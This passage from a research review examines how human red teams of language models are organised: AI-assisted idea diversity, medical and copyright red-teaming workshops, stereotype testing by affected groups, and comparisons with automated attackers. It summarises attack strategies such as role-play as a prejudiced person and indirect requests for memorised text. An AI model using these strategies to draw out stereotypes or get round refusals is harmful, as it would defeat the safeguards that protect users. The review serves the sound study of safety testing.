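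When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating. All three ratings stayed in the record. This preserves minority views that a majority vote would hide and lets the organiser see whether people disagreed about the harm or had read the instructions differently.

### Suggestions from AI tools

Testers can now ask a chatbot for ideas instead of depending on the organiser for examples. This may help each tester but make their ideas more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned the writers to work without AI, with the option of requesting one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five.

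Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to one AI idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained little.

The stories also became more similar to one another, by 11% of the full range of similarity scores among unaided writers when people could request one idea and by 9% when they could request five. The writers were partly anchored on the AI's suggestions, since their stories were about 5% closer to its ideas than unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits but the group loses. A competition that pays for each successful attack could create the same dilemma, because entrants would have good reason to use a tool that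 reduces the variety of attacks the organiser receives.

The effect can be much larger when everyone has the same narrow task. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which each participant submitted one idea. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where two of the researchers work, reports that 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts. According to Penn Today, only 6% were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people working without it. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

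If testers in a crowd all receive the same target and instructions and paste the task into the same chatbot, they are in effect consulting the same colleague. They will look like a nominal group, whose members work separately, but estimates of coverage based on the overlap in their findings will be as misleading as if they had copied one another.

### Newer models and a contrary result

Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the problem persists by comparing product ideas from AI with ideas from students. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10% for customers' willingness to buy, but they were less diverse as a set. The same was true in data from three other research teams, though the differences ranged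 from small to very large.

More recent models produced more diverse ideas, though less diverse than people's. Combining models from different companies, asking a model to reason in steps, and giving it random personas or design constraints also increased diversity. Combined with generating more ideas, these methods brought diversity almost to the human level. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they covered steadily more of the possibilities, but the models still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored.

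Most of these comparisons were between AI and people, rather than between people with and without AI help. Terwiesch and colleagues say that the effect on collective diversity needs more research, citing a 2025 article by Lee and Chung. But the methods that worked resemble STAR's. A chatbot that receives a different random rule, role and type of user from each tester is less likely to give them all the same answer.

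*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that seeing many AI ideas made a group's ideas more diverse but did not make the average idea more creative. Participants saw earlier participants' ideas before writing their own, and in some conditions they also saw ideas from ChatGPT. When people saw only one another's ideas, their ideas became more similar over time.

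The experiments probably disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Doshi and Hauser compared AI suggestions with no suggestions, whereas here the alternative was a chain of human ideas that was already narrowing. People might produce more diverse ideas with AI suggestions than by copying one another, but less diverse ideas than by working alone. The paper also suggests that working with a chatbot reduces diversity, while only seeing its ideas increases it. If so, an organiser might do better to show testers a few AI ideas than to have them write attacks with a chatbot.

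The kind of help may also matter. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that people who received a list of strategies from AI produced ideas that were more alike than those of people who received no AI response. A list of finished ideas had no significant effect on similarity at first. Over several rounds, however, diversity declined with both kinds of help but not among people without AI. The paper raises the concern that people may keep producing similar ideas after they stop using the tool. In red-teaming, a strategy hint may therefore narrow the range of attacks people try as much as a complete sample attack does.

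### AI suggestions for human red-teamers

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) is one of the few studies of AI suggestions that involve human red-teamers. Its tool rewrites attacks from the point of view of a persona, a description of a particular kind of user. In an automated test, this raised the attack success rate while keeping the prompts about as diverse as those from an existing method. The researchers then watched 11 red-teamers think aloud as they used personas, and some explored directions they would not have come up with themselves.

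Participants wrote personas in both the first and the third person, and were more reluctant to escalate harmful content in the first person. A persona can therefore influence how far testers escalate as well as what they try.

The study suggests that the tool can help an individual tester, but it did not test whether several testers using it would find different faults. Doshi and Hauser's writers also gained individually, but their stories became more alike. To find out whether the same happens in red-teaming, an organiser could randomly give some testers AI suggestions and others none, have everyone attack the same model, and compare the number of distinct faults each group finds in the same number of hours. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that brainstormers should start with human ideas and then bring in several AI models instead of one. Until someone runs such a test, that advice seems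 sensible for red teams too.

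## Exercises with specialists, affected people and mixed teams

Instructions and AI tools can give testers ideas, but a tester who has never studied medicine may still not notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong operation. Organisers therefore often recruit people for what they already know. Some are skilled at attacking models, while others know a subject, such as medicine or a regional language, or have experienced the harm the organisers are looking for.

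To find a fault, a tester has to think of an attack, carry it out and recognise a bad answer. Each kind of knowledge should help more with some of these steps than with others:

| What the tester brings | Thinking of an attack | Carrying it out | Recognising a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at attacking models | Knows what has worked on other models | Can find another approach when the model refuses | Little help unless the error is obvious |
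| Knowledge of a subject | Knows what professionals ask and which mistakes are dangerous | Can write realistic requests, but may give up after a refusal | Can spot an error that sounds plausible |
| Experience of the harm | Remembers situations in which it happened | Can tell which replies are worth pursuing | Can notice slights that others overlook |

One person may have more than one of these, like a doctor who has faced discrimination at work.

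### When testers need each other

The experiments on brainstorming and software inspection mostly favoured people who worked alone, but everyone in them could do the whole task. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives dangerous advice about a certain combination of drugs, and a tester has to complete all three steps to discover this:

| Tester | Thinks of the attack | Gets the model to answer | Recognises the error | Finds the fault |
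|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Security specialist | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Both together, each doing what they do best | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36% |

If the doctor and the specialist work separately and pool their results, the chance that at least one finds the fault is only about 10%. If they work together, the chance is about 20%, even if talking halves the number of attacks they have time to try.

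The result is different for two testers who are equally good at everything and would each find the fault 36% of the time. If they work separately, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them finds it. If they share a screen and try only as many attacks as one person would, the chance is 36%.

Working together is therefore most promising when a task needs several skills and no tester has them all. Even then, the testers don't need to spend the whole session together. The doctor could write down dangerous questions, the specialist could put them to the model, and the doctor could read the replies later. This avoids most of the waiting, although the doctor can't suggest follow-ups during the conversation.

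### Two medical workshops

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop, held before a conference on machine learning in health care, where 46 people tested language models. The organisers formed 12 groups of three to five, each with both clinical and technical participants. A clinician in each group described their daily work, and the group then thought of ways a chatbot might help with it. The groups had about two hours and could choose among four models.

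They reported 32 different prompts that led to potentially harmful answers, fewer than three per group. One prompt asked GPT-4o to answer as a joint replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with knee pain and pain shooting down the back of her leg. The model recommended a knee replacement. The group thought she probably had sciatica or another condition that would not justify the operation. A tester without medical training could easily have accepted the answer.

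Other errors were easier to recognise. One tester uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described how much straighter the spine had become. Medical knowledge may have helped the tester think of the question, but it was not needed to judge the reply, because the two images were identical.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger event in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested ChatGPT. Every table had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The participants wrote 376 different prompts, which the researchers ran on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o. Medical students reviewed the 1,504 replies and judged 20.1% of them inappropriate. At least one version replied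 inappropriately to 178 of the prompts, but all four did so for only 12.

Chang and colleagues observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed clinical situations, including ethically difficult ones, while more technical participants described ways of testing a model's limits. Finding some faults seems to have required both kinds of expertise. For example, the models answered no when asked directly whether it was appropriate to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but they gave no warning when asked to draft a letter containing a diagnosis that someone would leave in an office lobby. Devising this test took some knowledge of medical privacy and some skill with indirect prompts, though the published results do not show who contributed what.

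Both workshops asked people to write the kind of request that a well-meaning clinician might make. Chang and colleagues told participants not to use adversarial commands that nobody would use in real care. This suited the organisers' purpose, but it prevented skilled attackers from using many of their techniques. The workshops are therefore better evidence about the value of medical knowledge than about that of attacking skill.

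### Whether clinicians found what others missed

Balazadeh and colleagues write that clinicians can help identify weaknesses that developers without clinical training may not recognise. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, also says that teams of clinicians, computer scientists and other specialists search more comprehensively. Both claims are plausible, and the knee patient is a good example. But neither workshop had a group without clinicians, so neither can show how much the clinicians added.

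A researcher could test part of the claim without another workshop by giving the saved replies to technical staff and counting the errors they notice. This would measure only their ability to recognise bad answers. To learn who thinks of the attacks, an organiser would have to record who suggested each prompt during the session.

Readers also can't tell from the published results how often the groups repeated one another, because neither workshop reported which group wrote which prompt. The 32 prompts in Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop all differ in wording, but several expose similar weaknesses. After reading the prompts, the organisers sorted them into ten categories, placing some in more than one. Six involved invented facts, six misread images, and five fixating on a misleading detail.

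These categories allow a rough estimate of how much remained to be found. Two of the 35 category labels appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 6% chance that the next finding would belong to a new category. If each prompt counts as a separate finding, the estimate is 100%, because no prompt appears twice. The 6% is probably too low for medicine as a whole, because the organisers devised the categories to fit these prompts and many medical specialties had no representative at the workshop.

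Balazadeh and colleagues also repeated the prompts two to four months later. The faults recurred in 27 of 37 cases (73%) when they used a model on which a group had originally reported the fault. In the other cases, the model may have changed or its answers may simply vary, so a single failure to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the developers have fixed it.

The choice of model also affected the findings. Participants preferred ChatGPT, which accounted for 18 of the 32 prompts. When the researchers tried prompts on models for which no one had reported them, GPT-4o showed the fault in only four of 14 cases (29%), while the other models showed it in 52% to 73% of cases. A group that chooses the most familiar model may therefore miss faults that are common in others.

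### A search for copyrighted text

In November 2024, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston tested whether its internal chatbot would reproduce copyrighted or restricted text. Wen, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise*. The organisers divided 42 participants into four teams of about ten, deliberately mixing education, career stages and expertise. Some attended in person and others by video. In two hours, the teams documented 156 attempts to extract text from novels, news articles, scientific papers and clinical notes.

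The chatbot reproduced text from novels in 23% of attempts, but only dedications and single sentences. The teams extracted no exact text from the other sources. Recognising a success took little expertise because the testers could compare the chatbot's replies with the originals. Differences in professional knowledge therefore probably mattered less here than in the medical workshops, although people familiar with copyright law could help decide which matches were important.

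The published records include an example of repetition. An indirect request got a chatbot to reproduce a novel's dedication word for word. A tester then asked for it in Italian and then in English again, and the chatbot gave it each time. An analyst could count these as three successes, but they all reveal the same memorised passage.

The records also show a team correcting a false alarm. The chatbot filled in a time that was missing from a table of clinical data, which at first looked like leaked information. The testers later realised that they had given it the time in an earlier message. Software reviewers' meetings also helped remove false alarms, but here a single tester could have caught the mistake by rereading the conversation.

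Wen and colleagues do not break down the results by team or profession, so they cannot show whether mixing people led to more varied attacks. A team of ten is also large for a live discussion, since members who must take turns speaking will spend most of the time waiting. By January 2025, the exercise had led the institute to instruct its chatbot to avoid copyright infringement.

### Testers who have experienced the harm

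People who have experienced a harm may know things that no professional training covers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the Korean study of regional stereotypes whose strategy cards came up earlier, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. They explain that many Koreans consider these universities inferior to those in the capital, which can affect graduates' chances of finding work or a partner.

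The participants worked alone for 45 minutes, trying to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They made 82 attacks, averaging nearly seven exchanges each. They rated 52 of the attacks successful and 14 too ambiguous to judge.

Many participants based their attacks on things that had happened to them or that they feared. For example, a private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and wrote a role-play about such a parent. When a reply felt uncomfortably like something people had said to them before, participants asked more about it. In these cases, experience helped them choose a situation, keep a conversation going and recognise harm.

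Their techniques were less varied than their situations. The researchers gave everyone the same card with six strategies, and most participants kept it open while they worked. The following table shows how the researchers later classified the attacks, some of which used more than one strategy:

| Strategy | Testers who used it | Attacks | Rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play as a prejudiced person | 17 | 37 | 70% |
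| Seeking agreement with a biased claim | 14 | 25 | 68% |
| Asking for a report of what society thinks | 10 | 16 | 44% |
| Describing a scene of discrimination | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Pressing for stronger language | 7 | 9 | 100% |
| Making the request seem acceptable | 5 | 6 | 100% |

Five of these six strategies were on the card. The sixth, pressing for stronger language, worked every time, but testers may have used it mainly when a chatbot was already cooperating. The participants may have stayed close to the examples, as people did in the experiments on fixation. However, the researchers started from the card's categories when they classified the attacks, which made them more likely to find those strategies.

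One participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the characters and setting each time. Anthropic's crowd workers similarly reused templates with different words filled in. Changing the setting may have been more useful than changing words in a template, because a chatbot that avoids stereotypes when discussing a job interview might still use them when discussing a blind date.

Participants said that examples about their own universities, or successful prompts from other participants, would have been more useful than the general examples on the card. Such examples would probably help each person succeed sooner, but the experiments on fixation suggest that they could also lead everyone to test the same few situations.

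### Whether outsiders would have done worse

Participants believed that people without their experience would struggle with the task. One said that without it, "you can't ask deeper questions". But Kim and colleagues did not test any outsiders, so the study cannot show that insiders found more faults or different ones. The researchers call for a direct comparison.

STAR is better evidence on this point because it made the comparison, and it found no significant difference in success rates. But neither study compared the situations insiders and outsiders chose.

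Experience may also affect how people judge the replies. Participants in the Korean study often objected when a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life that individuals should overcome, or failed to reject a biased remark. In STAR, however, annotators from outside the targeted group seemed more likely to object when a remark went unchallenged. People who have experienced a harm may notice things that others miss, but others also raise this objection.

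### The psychological cost

The Korean participants completed questionnaires before and after the task. Their distress and negative feelings each rose by an average of about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually consider a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and had a lower opinion of their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

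Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some took the chatbot's insults as evidence of what other Koreans privately thought, because they knew it had learned from so much human writing. Even failed attacks could cause distress, and one participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call people like him inferior.

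Many participants nevertheless valued the work. Some felt proud of exposing a problem that could harm others, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. These reactions came from people who had volunteered after a warning about offensive content. The researchers had also excluded seven applicants with signs of possible trauma and monitored participants for distress. An open competition without such precautions could do more harm.

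The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of attacking one's own identity from the effect of reading offensive text in general. Some of the increase in stigma consciousness might also come from thinking about discrimination for most of an hour. The researchers did not test which of their precautions helped. These included screening, monitoring, a break with a breathing exercise, a debriefing and full payment for anyone who stopped early.

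These harms give organisers another reason to avoid unnecessary repetition. Repeating an attack on the television assistant only wastes time, but here it may expose another person to an insult. Sharing every successful conversation with the whole team could do the same. With a short description of the fault, colleagues would know what not to repeat without having to read the reply.

Kim and colleagues also suggest counting a good reply as an achievement. Participants complained that the chatbots discriminated in many ways but gave the same few safe answers. Collecting good replies could give developers examples to train on and give testers something to report besides insults to their own group.

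### Ordinary users and regional languages

People also discover harmful behaviour through everyday use, without being recruited as testers. In 2022, DeVos and colleagues used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops to study how users do this. They found that personal experience of social bias strongly guided what people looked for, according to the summary in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). This agrees with what the Korean participants described and suggests that people with similar lives will test similar things even if they never meet.

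The study covered both individual and collective work. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes the study's purpose as explaining why users, alone and together, often notice harms that expert-led audits miss. The study provides weaker evidence about whether users should work alone or together, because keeping a diary differs from attending a workshop in many ways besides the presence of other people.

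Language can limit what testers notice as much as experience can. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence held an exercise across the Asia-Pacific region. On 5 November, specialists in culture, languages and AI from nine countries met to test four models for stereotypes about groups in their own countries. They produced over 1,000 successful prompts, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. From 9 to 20 December, more than 300 people from seven of the countries took part online, looking for the same kinds of bias.

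Before the exercise, the testers helped identify the three most important concerns about bias in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. This made the targets more relevant than a single international list would have been. But three concerns for each of nine countries make at most 27, so testing all of them would still leave many local prejudices untested.

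The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that testers succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, and that the models' safeguards were weaker in those languages. An English-speaking team, however skilled, would have missed such faults. The number of successes alone would not prove weaker safeguards, because it also depends on how many attacks people tried in each language.

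Comparing attacks across languages is also difficult. IMDA and Humane Intelligence used software to group the English results by topic, but people analysed the regional-language results by hand, with the participants' help. An apparent difference in variety between English and Thai attacks, for example, could therefore come from the method of analysis. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later version of the exercise with a different focus, in which over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leak data.

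### Crowds and specialists on the same model

The first Asia-Pacific exercise almost allows a comparison between specialists and a crowd, since both groups looked for the same kinds of bias in the same four models. But the specialists met in person for a day, while the crowd worked online for 12 days a month later, and two of the countries did not take part in the online stage. If one group found more, the reason could be its time, setting or knowledge.

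The American exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe differ even more, because the open online event tested assistants for meals, travel and television, while the top scorers at CAMLIS attacked office software. Selecting people by score is a reasonable way to find skilled attackers, but it may produce a less varied team if the scoring favoured one style of attack. It would also miss a doctor who attacks clumsily but recognises dangerous answers.

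A fair test of whether a crowd or a team of specialists is more productive would give both the same model, instructions and number of hours. An organiser deciding whom to hire would also need to compare them at equal cost, because one doctor might cost as much as several crowd workers. The answer could also depend on the type of fault, with crowds better at finding offensive jokes and doctors better at finding wrong drug doses.

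### People and automated attackers

An early comparison of human and machine red-teaming tested both on the same model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a DeepMind chatbot 2,598 opening questions that paid people had written for an earlier project, and the same number from each of several automated methods. They used a program to judge whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

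The simplest method was to ask a language model to write a list of questions. Of the 500,000 it wrote, 3.7% led to offensive replies. Another method was to reward the attacking model for provoking such replies. Its most successful version did so over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The attacker had a high success rate because it kept using one idea, like a tester who copies a successful trick. A version under less pressure to maximise its success roughly matched the human testers in both effectiveness and variety of wording.

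People provoked the chatbot with offensive questions more often than the automated methods did. The judging program classified 36% of the human questions as offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% of the automated ones, depending on the method. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated testing focused on different kinds of failure and could complement each other.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The percentages describe the questions rather than the faults behind the replies, and an offensive question and a polite one may expose the same fault. The people had written their questions before this comparison, so they could not adapt to the chatbot's answers as a red-teamer normally would. The researchers had also trained the judging program on conversations from the same human collection, which may have made it better at recognising the kinds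 of failure that people had provoked.

Both the chatbot and the automated attackers are now several generations old, so their success rates are only of historical interest. Later research has done little to clarify how automated attackers compare with people. Most of the works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were about automated attacks, and nearly all studies of such methods keep the requests fixed and change the algorithm. Such studies show which algorithm succeeds most often, but not which faults people would have found instead.

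A newer comparison would need to count distinct faults. Suppose people find 12 faults in the television assistant and a program finds 30, including 10 of the 12. Dropping the people would lose two faults, even though the program found far more overall. Whether those two justify the cost of using people depends on how serious they are and whether a second program would have found them for less money.

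### Working together or alone

None of these exercises randomly assigned people to work together or alone. The medical workshops and the copyright exercise put everyone in teams, while the Korean study had everyone work alone. The instruction experiment by Feffer and colleagues was controlled, but its attackers were language models, and it did not vary their expertise or whether they worked at the same time. The best evidence that people find more faults when they test separately therefore still comes from studies of brainstorming and software inspection, where participants did not depend on one another's professional knowledge.

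An experiment could test whether that difference matters. An organiser might recruit 40 clinicians and 40 skilled attackers, and randomly form 20 groups with two of each. Ten groups would work together, and the members of the other ten would work alone before someone pooled their findings. Everyone would have the same number of hours to test the same two systems, a medical chatbot and the television assistant. Judges who did not know how the groups had worked would count the distinct faults each group found.

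If combining skills is the main benefit of teamwork, the groups that worked together should do better on the medical chatbot but not on the television assistant, which anyone can test. If they did worse on both, waiting and fixation would probably matter more than combined skills. With ten groups per condition, the experiment could detect a difference as large as those in the brainstorming studies, but it might miss a smaller one that would still matter to an organiser.

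## Interviews and reviews of how red teams work

Several researchers have asked red-teamers how they work. Interviews can reveal what people do, what they believe and why, including details missing from attack records, such as who chose the targets or who told the team to stop. They can't show whether one way of working finds more faults than another, because nobody knows what the same people would have found if they had worked differently. People also tend to overrate group work, as the brainstorming studies showed, so a tester's praise for teamwork is weak evidence that it helped.

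*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) relied on interviews partly because outsiders can rarely watch red teaming. Companies test in private, and academics usually keep projects confidential until they publish. Interviews also let the researchers ask participants for their reasons, which observation alone would not reveal. To discourage idealised accounts, the researchers read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about particular decisions.

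The 22 participants had created or reused red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts that researchers can try on many models to provoke harmful output. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three worked in industry.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China, including company testers, contractors, engineers and university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) is based on 26 interviews, mostly from the second half of 2023, and observation of three public events. These samples are small and not representative, so they are better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens.

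### Who decides what to test

Some of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had little say in what they tested. One worked for a social media company whose AI system wrote comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on his team monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions covered only those keywords. Another participant, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. A team can easily calculate how much of such a list it has covered, but it could test every term and still miss every fault that doesn't involve one.

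Managers could also cut a test short. One contractor's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and made it produce false disaster reports. The organisation's leaders first thought the reports might be useful for publicity, but later ordered the team to stop. According to the contractor, the leaders were furious and wanted the blue team (the defenders) to win. Another participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

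Ren and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to timing. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release, when a serious fault is expensive to fix. A list of findings may therefore be short because managers stopped the search rather than because the system had few faults.

The dataset builders had more freedom, but their choices could limit what many later teams looked for. One builder used mostly prompts about illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another builder's team collected examples of social stigma from people and research papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets and usually accepted the categories of harm that came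 with them.

### Open instructions or a list

The practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much to tell testers. One preferred to impose little structure so that people could find harms that the organisers had not considered. Another objected that telling crowd workers what counts as harmful replaces their values with the organiser's. A third valued lists of risks because they ensure that somebody checks the known ones. But he said that even when organisers invite testers to look further, "they often lean back on that list" and report problems in the categories they were given. This sounds like fixation, although he was describing his experience rather than a comparison with testers who had no list.

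Feffer and colleagues identified the same trade-off in their 2024 review of six exercises and 104 research papers. Open instructions avoid steering testers towards the organisers' priorities, but the findings may have little to do with how people will use the model. Open instructions don't guarantee variety either. In Anthropic's crowd task, some testers kept returning to one area of risk because they could easily produce harmful output there.

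None of the six exercises combined a crowd with open instructions and generous resources. Feffer and colleagues suggest that this combination could produce more variety, because testers would have less reason to choose quick successes. They say specialists would still need to help judge the results. The 2025 Arena contest gave a crowd plenty of time but set the target behaviours, so it did not test this idea.

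### How testers learn from one another

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the earliest of the interview studies and is now mainly of historical interest. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of attacks, and most interviewees attacked models in their own time. Few belonged to a formal team, but Inie and colleagues included "team effort" in their definition of red-teaming because participants borrowed from one another so freely.

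One participant described a group of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who met in group chats, took up one another's ideas and produced many variations on them. Professionals also used Twitter as a source. One professional team started with an academic framework, then began building new tools by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Professional red-teamers from different companies shared an invitation-only chat group.

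Testers who seemed to be working alone were therefore not fully independent, and companies that never exchanged results could still have tried the same attacks. Sharing was probably less common than the interviews suggest, because the researchers looked for interviewees who shared their work online.

Most participants had no structured way of recording their prompts or the model's replies, and many thought they should have one. Much of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered around the internet. Without better records, nobody could later tell whether two people had found the same fault independently or one had copied the other.

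Ideas can spread just as quickly inside a company. One of Ren and colleagues' participants found that ChatGPT could rewrite the same false information in many ways, and his whole team adopted the method. He said the red team then began to lead its exercises against the larger blue team. The method clearly produced more attacks, but they did not necessarily expose more weaknesses.

Testers may also pick up ideas from the developers. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for bugs from the developers' point of view and become less creative. Singh and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know too little about models may not know where to begin, while those who know a lot may keep looking for familiar failures. Both views are plausible, but neither study measured how familiarity affected what testers found.

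### Dividing the work and handling duplicates

The teams that Ren and colleagues describe avoided some duplication by dividing the work beforehand. At a company with a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, the team met each day to assign areas, so that "one person may attack A, while I focus on B". The team with the keyword lists did something similar. However, each area then depends on one person's ideas, and the team can't use overlap between members' findings to estimate what it has missed.

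On the government chatbot, by contrast, a manager told the outside expert's team to use its imagination and avoid strategies already documented online, reasoning that engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. This rule stops testers from all trying the same famous attack, but it also means nobody checks whether the engineers fixed the known weaknesses. Ren and colleagues concluded that organisations often push red-teamers towards novelty and away from thorough testing of known weaknesses.

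Four participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study also warned that a dataset can seem broad even when many of its prompts differ by only a few words. One had used BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions with more than 100 labelled actions, and found that most of its sentences reworded the same actions. Another saw similar repetition in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions.

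The participants talked about balancing coverage with diversity, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe no formal procedure for merging duplicates. Merging them is difficult at large scale. One participant, who had helped run a competition with more than two million conversations, said it was not feasible to hire people to read them all.

People also copy entire datasets. When the researchers searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, they stopped after 100 results because many of the later ones duplicated datasets already seen. Reusing data makes it fairer to compare two methods, since both are tried on the same prompts. But ten teams that test a model with the same dataset don't cover ten times as many possible faults as one team would.

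Repeated findings can help persuade a company to act. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example" because people push back. When someone reports a strange reply, co-workers look for similar ones and try to identify a pattern. An organiser who deletes near-duplicates too early may therefore discard the evidence needed to get a fault fixed. Grouping them under one finding and keeping the originals would be safer.

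### The case for mixed teams

Feffer and colleagues argue that a team's composition biases which risks it explores. In the exercises they reviewed, crowd workers focused on risks that were easy to attack and may have left more complex ones untested. Specialists set different priorities and went into more detail, but they also had far more time. Crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release.

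Feffer and colleagues suggest combining specialists with crowd workers, because choosing specialists by hand introduces the organiser's biases and crowd workers may lack the necessary knowledge. They also propose that organisers report the mix of insiders and outsiders, the members' expertise and incentives, and the team's likely blind spots. These details would make exercises easier to compare, though they would not prove that a mixed team works better.

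In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) call red-teaming "fundamentally a team exercise" and argue that it should bring together people with different jobs. Technical staff would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulations, ethicists for conflicts of values, and subject specialists for harm in real use. The team would start before anyone builds a model, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continue until the system is retired.

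On a team testing the television assistant, an engineer might test whether the spoiler rule holds, a lawyer might ask what the company does with viewing records, and a television critic might notice that the assistant's recommendations give away endings. A team of only engineers could easily overlook the last two problems.

The argument for mixed teams is persuasive for questions that no single profession can answer, but Majumdar and colleagues do not compare mixed teams with other teams. Members of a mixed team also do not have to work together from the start, since the engineer, the lawyer and the critic can each search separately before they meet.

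Majumdar and colleagues also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team throughout. This could help developers fix faults sooner, but it would expose red-teamers to the developers' way of thinking, which the university researcher warned about.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found little cross-functional work among dataset builders. None of the 22 participants reported red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Some saw a need for such experts, and one said that judging whether instructions for making a poison are accurate requires a professional. The finding does not describe all red-teaming, because the researchers recruited people who work with public datasets, and the medical workshops described earlier brought clinicians and programmers together.

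Specialists can't always stand in for users either. An engineer told Ren and colleagues about psychologists who had helped develop an AI therapy system. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from an AI. The company shortened them after finding that users became impatient with long ones.

### Whose findings count

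Singh and colleagues found disagreement about whose findings to trust. An expert in AI governance complained that companies recruited people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should consider their results valid. A physician who also works on machine learning worried instead about research done without medical specialists. She had read papers in which researchers working without them had set up the task badly or trained a model that was of no use in medicine.

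Red teamers' personal backgrounds also affect which tests they think of. At DEF CON, a student from a small town in India asked a model about her home town, a test few security specialists would have thought of, and received only a general answer.

Whether a finding is acted on can also depend on the tester's position in the organisation. In one government project described by Ren and colleagues, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such testers may find it hard to insist that a product needs expensive changes, however good their evidence is.

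Feffer and colleagues point out that internal red teams may have conflicting interests that keep them from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams may recommend it but cannot enforce it. None of the six exercises they reviewed, all from 2023 or earlier, led a company to withhold its model.

Companies also rarely told the outside testers in Singh and colleagues' study what had been done about the problems they reported. One tester said he couldn't tell whether his team's work had changed anything. Without this feedback, it is harder for testers to learn which reports are useful or to check whether a fix worked.

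Confidentiality agreements can prevent a finding from reaching the company. Some contracted testers chose not to discuss a safety problem with the company because they might want to write about it publicly later and feared breaking their agreement. Testers then report fewer faults than they noticed, and the reason cannot be determined from statistical estimates based on the reports.

### Who gets the distressing work

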